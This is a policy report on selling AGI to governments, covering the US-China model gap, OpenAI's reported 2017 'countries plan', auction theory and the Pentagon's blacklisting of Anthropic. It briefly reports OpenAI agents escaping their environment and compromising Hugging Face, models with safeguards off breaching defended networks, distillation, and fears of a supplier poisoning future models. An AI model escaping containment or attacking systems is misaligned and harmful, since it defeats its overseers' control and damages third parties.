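# Selling AGI to Governments and the Race Between Great Powers to Acquire It

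## The technology, the companies and the two leading states

A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Governments already buy their products, and some want more than an ordinary customer gets: a share of the company, a version nobody else has, or a veto over who else may buy. If these companies can build a technology that may decide the balance of power between states, who gets it, and on what terms?

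### What the companies are building

The technology at issue is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* defines it in much the same way. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the term for AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A system that equaled competent professionals without beating them would be AGI under Brookings' definition but not under OpenAI's, so a government and a company could sign a contract about "AGI" and later disagree in good faith about whether it had arrived. Such a disagreement may come soon. In early September 2026, around the release of the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, were already speaking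 of AGI's arrival.

Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. The word can be ambiguous in American policy documents, because since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Models lose that status quickly. GPT-5 was at the frontier when OpenAI released it in August 2025. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind the frontier.

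A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model's answers are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The chips and computing time are called compute, which a developer needs first to train the model and then to run it for users. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records on AI models, estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure it marks as speculative. Its estimate for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, is 5.8 × 10²⁴, or roughly an eleventh as much. Yet the two models score 150.0 and 148.2, respectively, on Epoch's index of general capability. One pair of models is limited evidence, but it suggests that a developer five months behind can reach similar capability with far less training compute.

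### Three ways to supply a model

A government can get remote access to a model, have it installed on its own secure computers, or get a copy of the weights. The most important question is who controls the model after the deal.

Under remote access, the model stays on the seller's machines, and the customer sends requests and receives answers over a network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls such models "closed weight" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, meaning that their parameters are private and customers can reach them only through interfaces the developer controls. The seller can monitor the traffic, refuse some requests, change the model overnight or close the account. A government with legal power over the seller can order it to do any of these things, so a foreign ministry that rents an American model depends on the US government as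 well as on the company.

A customer with only remote access to a model can still collect its answers in bulk and train another model on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has reported large-scale distillation by three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. Brookings considers distillation only part of the reason Chinese models come so close to American ones with less compute, since Chinese laboratories also publish innovations of their own.

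A government with secrets to protect may not want to send its questions to a company's servers. The seller can instead install the model on the government's own secure computers, possibly with no connection to the outside world. The seller then cannot see what officials do with the model or shut it off remotely. How much control the buyer gains over the model depends on the engineering and the contract. For example, a sealed installation might let officials use the model while encryption keeps them from copying the weights. The seller also controls the supply of new versions, which gives it considerable leverage when newer models overtake a frontier model within months.

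A seller loses control of a model once someone else has a copy of its weights. The holder can run the model, change it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. An open-weight model gives everyone this control, because anyone may download its weights. To test DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, CAISI ran its own copy of the model on Nvidia chips in the cloud. It used the developer's recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had no way to stop an agency of a rival government from running its best model.

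Open weights still don't make a state fully independent. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes them from open source, where the developer also releases the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the usual definition of open source. A state that downloads the weights can therefore keep the model indefinitely but can't rebuild it, and must either wait for the developer to release a newer one or learn to train its own. It also needs chips, so whoever controls their supply keeps some leverage.

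Most of the top American models are closed and paid for, as Brookings notes, while most of China's leading models are free to download. Exceptions include Google's Gemma models and Amazon's Ergo. In general, a third country that chooses a Chinese model over an American one accepts somewhat weaker performance in exchange for a model that no one else can switch off.

### How far apart the two countries are

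As of December 2026, three American companies make the strongest models available to the public: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra and Google with Gemini 4. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. No other country has firms at this level, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the competition "fundamentally a two-country race."

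Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He takes an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, the testing company Artificial Analysis's scale for comparing models over time, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2, the overall leader, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

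The 93-day lag is made up of the 64 days Kimi was behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and the 29 days that had passed since. Measured this way, the lag grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops. Several flagship open models since 2024 have been two to six months behind at launch: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Other broad measures fall in the same range. Epoch AI put the average at four months for the first part of 2026, and Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

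However, this compares open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Chinese companies sometimes offer a model to customers before publishing its weights, so counting from the date the weights appear makes China look slightly slower than it was. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and posted its weights later that month, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. A larger omission, which Raschka points out, is that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. There is good reason to think they hold stronger models back. Within days of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Governments seeking privileged access would most want these unreleased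 models, but nobody outside the companies can say how far apart the two countries are on them.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but eight months behind by CAISI's estimate. CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match and rises toward one as ability exceeds difficulty. On the resulting scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about twelve times the odds of solving any given task.

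The gap behind that average varies widely by test. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the scores. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent comparison of 17 benchmarks, also found a wider gap on private tests, where open models trailed by eight to ten months, than on public ones, where they trailed by four to six. This is probably because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, or train on them by accident. An index that relies on published tests will therefore tend to understate the gap.

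Defense ministries probably care more about skill at cyberattack than about mathematics, and the estimated lag in cyber is a little longer. In July 2026 AISI found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that estimate for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Kimi K3, which Moonshot claimed was comparable to the best American models, scored 32.2% on cyber tasks in a joint British and American government test, while top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

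How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how quickly the models improve. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December 1, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off had broken into a much better defended network, with no deliberately planted way in, on every completed run. At that pace, a country eight months behind could break into the first network but not the second. A gap in percentage points can also mislead, because scores bunch together near the top of any test that the best models have almost mastered. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

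A lag in months also compares only the best model on each side. It doesn't measure how many copies each country can run, which depends on compute. Brookings expects Chinese developers to stay behind on compute for the foreseeable future because they have less money and US export controls restrict their access to advanced chips. JPMorganChase agrees that hardware is the clearest American advantage but finds the overall lead narrower and more fragile than people suppose. It describes the United States as betting on the most capable models, and China as betting on using good-enough models throughout its economy and selling them abroad. If China's bet is right, a three-month lag at the frontier may not matter much.

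### Power in few hands, and haste

Whether such a lead is worth fighting over depends on whether the contest is zero-sum or positive-sum. In a zero-sum contest, such as a poker game among friends for cash, one side's gain equals the other's loss. In a positive-sum contest, the total can grow. For example, two neighbors who share a car to work both save on fuel, even if they haggle over who drives.

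AI competition is partly positive-sum and partly zero-sum. A drug that a Chinese model helps to discover will cure American patients too, but only one country can be ahead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of it only as zero-sum in September 2026, when he ruled out a pause, arguing that China would not pause: "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." Much of the argument about AGI is over whether the contest is negative-sum, meaning that both sides would finish worse off than if they had never competed.

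That argument involves two fears. The first is that very few people will end up in control. A company, a government or a faction inside a government might gain sole use of a system so capable that nobody else could resist it. Strategists call a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a decisive strategic advantage. This danger of concentrated control is greatest when the AI does exactly what its owner wants.

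The other fear is that rivals will cut corners to build AGI first, and that no one will control the result. Some of the plainest warnings come from inside the companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had made enough progress on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) and on monitoring to keep advancing responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios reports that the month before, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that the company had paused parts of its frontier work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

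Readers can reasonably discount such statements somewhat, since most of the people making them are still building the technology. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. But even if a company is insincere about wanting rules, it may still be right that it would lose ground by slowing down alone.

The fears of a race and of a monopoly are hard to address together because reducing one risk can worsen the other. A single project that built AGI on everyone's behalf would eliminate the race but give whoever ran it a monopoly. If every developer published its model weights, there would be no monopoly, but all rivals would start from the same point and be able to remove the safeguards, and the weights could not be recalled.

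## Auctioning AGI to rival governments

If every great power feared that a rival would get a certain technology, the company that owned it could offer it to the highest bidder. People who worked at OpenAI in 2017 say its leaders considered something like this, but OpenAI disputes their description. Two decades earlier, economists had shown how a seller could profit from that kind of fear, and that it may earn the most by selling to nobody.

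### The "countries plan"

The fullest account is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 *New Yorker* article about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2017 Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In a presentation to executives on avoiding a catastrophic arms race, Hedley suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI laboratories, which would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO to see that the technology was used safely. As Hedley recalls, Greg Brockman, a co-founder who is now OpenAI's president, didn't understand how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking how to raise more money and win.

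According to Farrow and Marantz, Brockman countered with a proposal to make money from the rivalry between the great powers, including China and Russia, perhaps by getting them to bid against each other. Inside OpenAI this became known as the "countries plan." Jack Clark, then the policy director, compared it to "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every country would have to fund OpenAI. PC Gamer also quotes this remark in *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against*. Executives discussed the plan with at least one potential donor, but the leadership dropped it later that month after several employees talked about quitting. (Landymore writes in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan to Pit World* that this happened months later, which appears to be a mistake.) Hedley believes that the prospect of losing staff mattered more to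 Altman than the risk of a war between great powers.

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* tell a somewhat different story, in an article that To Vima republished. In their version, Hedley's own presentation gave Brockman the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to destabilize the world order. Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia and China was tantamount to treason and considered quitting. Hagey and Jin say people at OpenAI discussed the idea only briefly. A sale to all five powers is also quite different from a bidding war, since no buyer would get ahead of the others.

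OpenAI calls the *New Yorker*'s characterization "ridiculous." It says that nobody took such a plan seriously, and that people at most "batted around at a high level" ideas about frameworks for encouraging cooperation between nations. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz mentioned another of the company's defenses, that people had discussed giving AGI to other countries, not selling it. Marantz was being sarcastic, but the distinction matters because a gift to every major power would raise no money and would leave none of them with an exclusive lead.

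Both sides agree that there were conversations about AGI and foreign governments, but they disagree about the purpose and how serious anyone was. Farrow and Marantz cite records from the time, alongside interviews, for Brockman's counterproposal and for the executives' growing enthusiasm. Much of the rest relies on memory. The best-known line, "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not for A.I.?", is Hedley's paraphrase of what the thinking seemed to be, and nobody has shown that Brockman said it. The mention of a bidding war is also qualified with "perhaps." Clark and Amodei now help to run OpenAI's chief competitor, which is a reason for some caution about their recollections. Still, the reported threats to resign suggest that employees were responding to more than a stray remark. Brockman probably did propose raising money from rival governments, and some colleagues took the proposal seriously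 enough to be alarmed. It is much harder to tell how close the proposal came to being company policy, and none of these accounts describes OpenAI offering AGI to a foreign government.

A version of the story had been public since 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired earlier that year, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company's leadership had once laid out a plan to fund and sell AGI through a bidding war between the United States, China and Russia. He said he had heard this from several people, "not from my time at OpenAI, and I haven't seen the memo." Those people may well be the same ones who later spoke to the *New Yorker*, so his account adds little independent support. Al-Sibai asked OpenAI about the bidding war for *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* and reported no answer. The company had told another outlet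 only that it disagreed with Aschenbrenner's description of its work in general.

OpenAI's stated policy is now nearly the opposite of the countries plan. Its listed principles for deals with foreign governments include building a broad coalition to promote American-built "democratic AI" and keeping the most advanced infrastructure in the United States. The Edge Singapore reported that OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has also suggested a worldwide body that might include China and resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hedley proposed something similar in 2017.

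### How a seller could profit from fear

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies auctions in which losing bidders are harmed by an amount that depends on who wins, whereas losers in an ordinary auction are no worse off than before. Buyers cannot avoid this harm by staying out of the auction. The paper's examples include a patent that lets one firm undercut its competitors and the nuclear arsenal that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union.

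Suppose two states each value owning an AGI system at 10, and each loses 30 if only its rival owns it. If one of them is certain to get the system, each state is choosing between a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, so each will bid up to 40. Competition between them drives the price to about 40. The winner gains 10 but pays about 40, so it ends up at about −30, the same as the loser.

The seller can earn even more by charging both states for not selling the system to either. It asks each state for slightly less than 30 and threatens that if only one agrees, that state can buy the system for slightly less than 10 instead. If its rival agrees, a state loses 30 by refusing but pays slightly less than that by agreeing. If its rival refuses, a state neither gains nor loses by refusing, but by agreeing it can buy a system worth 10 at a small discount. Each state is therefore slightly better off agreeing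 whatever its rival does, so both pay, and the seller collects almost 60 and keeps the system.

| What the seller does | State A | State B | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never offers the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sells it to A for 40 | −30 | −30 | 40 | −20 |
| Collects 30 from each, sells to nobody | −30 | −30 | 60 | 0 |

In general, if ownership is worth *v* to a state and a rival's sole ownership does it harm *h*, a sale brings in *v* + *h* and selling to nobody brings in 2*h*. Selling to nobody therefore earns more whenever *h* is greater than *v*. Adding states makes it more attractive still, because each one pays to prevent a sale. Five identical states would pay 150 in total to prevent a sale, while a sale to one of them would bring in 40. Jehiel and colleagues prove that, when the seller knows what each buyer stands to gain and lose, no other way of selling a single object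 can earn more, apart from the tiny discounts. They also show that the outcome is efficient, meaning that it gives the largest total benefit for everyone involved. The seller has a reason to prevent harm because it can charge for doing so. But the states get none of the benefit, and would have been better off if there had been no seller.

Clark's phrase fits this scheme well. In a prisoner's dilemma, one choice is better for each party whatever the other does, but if both make it, they end up worse off than if neither had. Here each state ends at −30, but if both had refused, both would have ended at zero. The obvious defense is a pact to refuse, but Jehiel and colleagues show that such pacts collapse if the buyers can't pay one another, because each gains by deserting. The gain here is only the seller's small discount, so a modest penalty could hold the pact together unless the seller offered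 a bigger reward. If the buyers can pay one another, they can almost always find an agreement that leaves them better off, although a seller who expects this can design an offer to tempt one of them to leave. Hedley's international body could have become a pact of this kind.

A real seller wouldn't know how badly each state wanted the system or what that state would do with it. Jehiel and colleagues analyze a case with two buyers where the value of winning to each buyer and the harm its win would cause the other are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller's best scheme charges each buyer at least 3/8, even one with no chance of winning. It also sets a minimum price of 3/4, compared with 1/2 if losing did no harm, because selling less often lets the seller charge the losers more.

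In this version, bids show how much each buyer values the system, but nothing makes a buyer reveal how much it would harm the others. A government that planned to use AGI ruthlessly could bid exactly as much as one that planned to use it with restraint. The seller therefore has to go by average harm, and will sometimes sell to a buyer who does far more damage than the sale is worth.

The theory also applies when there is only one bidder, as long as it believes there is another. According to Landymore's summary of the *New Yorker* article, Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials, starting in 2017, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When asked for a source, he said he had "heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was just a sales pitch.

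All of this assumes that a state is harmed if its rival owns AGI. If each state expected to benefit from the other's AGI, for example through new medicines, it would prefer to wait and let the other pay.

### What could go wrong for the seller

The seller needs its threats to be believed, but it has good reasons not to carry them out. Once one state has refused, selling to the other brings in less than 10, while the state that refused would pay up to 30 to stop the sale, so the seller would rather reopen negotiations. A state that foresees this can refuse at first and then haggle. The promise to sell to nobody is just as hard to believe, since a seller who has collected 60 still has the system and could get up to another 40 by selling it. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit, and they expect everyone as a group to be worse off when it can't. Ukraine could commit by destroying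 missiles. A company can delete its model weights, but it would struggle to prove that no other copy existed, and its researchers would still know how to train a replacement.

An even more important difference between software and a missile is that a company can copy its weights for almost nothing and supply both states. Jehiel and colleagues assume a single object that only one buyer can have. Suppose that owning the system alongside a rival is worth 5 to each state. A state that would otherwise face a rival with sole ownership will pay up to 35 for its own copy, because it gains 5 and avoids a loss of 30. The seller then collects 70, which beats the 60 for selling to nobody. If joint ownership instead made each state worse off by 5, perhaps because each then had to guard against the other, the seller would collect only 50 and would do better to keep the system. Whether the seller restrains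 itself therefore depends on how dangerous the world becomes when everyone has AGI. The plan that Hagey and Jin describe, a sale to all the Security Council's nuclear powers, looks more natural for software than an exclusive auction does.

A buyer of exclusive access would also worry about how long the exclusivity would last. By Raschka's measure, open-weight models trail closed ones by only about three months. If doing a harm of 30 takes years of sole possession, a three-month lead may allow only a fraction of that harm, and bids will shrink accordingly. Aschenbrenner would object that a few months could be decisive once AI is speeding up its own development. He told Patel that a year might separate a roughly human-level system from a vastly superhuman one, and that even six months would matter a great deal. On that view, governments would bid enormous sums and would also be strongly tempted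 to get the system some other way.

Theft is the cheapest alternative to buying. If a state can reliably steal a copy at a cost of 5, and owning AGI alongside its rival is worth nothing whether the copy is bought or stolen, it will pay no more than 5 to avoid being left out. The seller's takings from two such states fall from 60 to 10. Aschenbrenner told Patel in 2024 that stealing the leading laboratories' secrets was "extremely easy." He cited a man under indictment for taking important AI code to China. The man, he said, had evaded his employer's monitoring by pasting the code into Apple Notes and exporting it as a PDF. Security may have improved since then, but a company that asked governments for vast sums would also show their intelligence services how valuable the weights were.

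A state might also seize the system instead of buying it. Aschenbrenner brought up the bidding war while arguing against building large AI data centers in the Gulf, where he feared that a host government might seize the chips or copy the weights. The seller's own government could do the same, since it has legal power over the company and its staff. If it can forbid a sale to its rival, for example through export controls, the company can't use the threat of that sale to raise the price. In the worked example, the home state would then pay at most 10, the value of the system to itself, and nothing if it could take the system. The rival also wouldn't pay 30 to keep the system from a government that could requisition it anyway. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to step in once AI could decide wars, either by nationalizing the laboratories or by treating them like defense contractors. He may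 be wrong about the form, but it's hard to imagine an American government letting a company in San Francisco take bids from Moscow.

A more basic obstacle in 2017 was that OpenAI had no AGI to sell. It had around 60 employees, according to To Vima, and was cutting jobs. Governments would have been paying for research that might lead to AGI, and if all of them had refused, there might have been much less to fear. A state would have had reason to contribute mainly because it expected others to. That would explain why Clark thought the plan made withholding funds "kind of dangerous."

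### How nuclear weapons actually changed hands

The United States built the first atomic bombs in a government project and did not auction them. It partnered with Britain, its wartime ally. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Aschenbrenner offers as a model for AGI, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their efforts and not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. The Soviet Union relied partly on espionage. Patel retells an anecdote from the historian Richard Rhodes in which a Soviet scientist proposes a better design, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, orders him to copy the American bomb or see his family turned to "camp dust." In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which failed.

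Fear of a rival did persuade governments to pay for nuclear weapons research. But Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the bomb, couldn't threaten to take its designs to Moscow if Washington cut the budget. The closest thing to a commercial market came later, when the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan gave none of these customers exclusive rights, as one might expect when designs are easy to copy.

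The best historical match for the auction theory is Ukraine, which earned money by not selling its nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia did not need these aging weapons but badly wanted to keep them from spreading, and several other countries were interested in buying nuclear material or complete weapons. Ukraine agreed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and began dismantling the arsenal. In return, Jehiel and colleagues report, the United States pledged a first payment of $175 million. In 1994 it gave $350 million in economic aid and $350 million for dismantling, and President Clinton added $200 million. Russia apparently canceled about $900 million of debt. China struck a similar bargain that year, agreeing not to sell two types of missile to Arab countries, while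 the United States lifted an embargo on satellite exports to China.

These sums come to just under $2 billion for Ukraine, even if none of them overlap. One estimate put the cost of maintaining a working arsenal at more than $5 billion *a year*, and Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine was therefore in a weak position to hold out for the price the theory says an ideal seller could charge, which is what the other powers would pay to prevent the outcome they feared most. Jehiel and colleagues claim only that their model adds "an economic element" to the explanation of what Ukraine did, which seems about right. An AI company's weights would be far cheaper to keep than missiles, but they could lose most of their value within months as newer models overtook them, so the company couldn't hold out for long either.

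In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. In the auction theory, the concern is whether the seller will keep its word, but here Russia, one of the buyers, broke its promise long after Ukraine had given up the missiles.

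## Governments as customers, partners and shareholders of AI companies

In the auction model, one seller faces several frightened governments. In July 2025, by contrast, the Pentagon was a single buyer with four competing sellers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each under a contract worth up to $200 million. Other governments have become partners of AI companies by hosting their data centers, and in 2026 the US government discussed becoming a shareholder. These deals differ in how exclusive they are, who can end them, who decides what the AI may do, and who learns its capabilities.

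| | Customer: the Pentagon | Partner: a Gulf state hosting a data center | Shareholder: a US stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it exclusive? | No, the same firms sell to everyone else | No, OpenAI wants many partner countries | No, shares alone bring no private access to models |
| Who can end it? | Either side | The firm, the host or Washington | The state, by selling its shares |
| Who sets the rules of use? | The contract, hence the dispute below | The firm, within US law | The firm, unless the shares carry special rights |
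| Who learns what the system can do? | The state sees how it performs on secret work, and the firm knows the training | Mainly the firm | Mainly the firm |

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest history of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026 Claude Gov's terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not treated those limits as a security risk, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months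 of vetting.

The two limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems. There, the company can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The Pentagon therefore knew much more than Anthropic about how Claude was being used in secret work, though it couldn't fully inspect what training had put into the model.

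In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on how Claude could be used and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon answered that the law already limits what it may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use."

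Amodei argues for the two limits on different grounds. The limit on autonomous weapons depends on what Claude can do reliably, so it could lapse as models improve. It is like an aircraft maker telling the air force how fast a jet can safely fly. The limit on surveillance is partly a judgment about what a democracy should permit. That is closer to choosing the jet's targets, which an aircraft maker doesn't do, so the Pentagon has a stronger objection to a company deciding.

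In December 2025, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Anthropic's leaders said that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but it made the dispute worse. Michael took it as a claim to approve operations, and a company does in effect have a veto if a commander has to call it before acting.

Michael's other grievance concerned the raid of January 3, 2026, in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that, according to press reports Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor, about Claude's role in the raid. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Amodei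 told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk," or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to do without. Amodei refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

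The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

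### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic sued over each in a different court on March 9. Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and refers to "any person."

Lin, who heard the case under the older law, blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The government had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic presented evidence that it could not do this, the government argued that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would, and held that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it. She left the Pentagon free to buy AI from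 other companies.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk even with "noble intentions," because the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the majority wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber." On free speech, the majority found that Anthropic had lost the business because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

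Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage," Congress meant deliberate deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology industry group that had backed Anthropic in court, raises a similar concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

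The two rulings are legally compatible, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. They disagree more sharply about why Hegseth acted. The evidence for retaliation is substantial. His announcement accused Anthropic of "arrogance," and Michael's memo justifying the label complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The government's best reply is that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that Hegseth acted only after it refused his terms. Both explanations may be partly right. The refusal would probably have cost Anthropic its contract in any case, but the ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company is much harder to explain without the public dispute.

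The government's concern about future versions also has some merit. Tests may miss a behavior that appears only in rare conditions, and the Pentagon can't easily rule one out by examining the weights. But the government conceded that this is true of every supplier's models. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a better case for treating Anthropic differently. It argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for those who depend on it. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered at the D.C. Circuit hearing that a government that doesn't trust a model can simply decline to buy it. The government's lawyer said the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

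Government lawyers also retreated from Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told Lin that the designation under the older law would let defense contractors keep using Claude for other work, and even use it to write military software.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The label under the 2018 law remains in force until a court rules otherwise.

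### Rivals step in, and the White House relents

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater," though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Claude. Michael told reporters that military users liked the newer ChatGPT models better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He also said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of who was right in the dispute, because the leading company can change every month.

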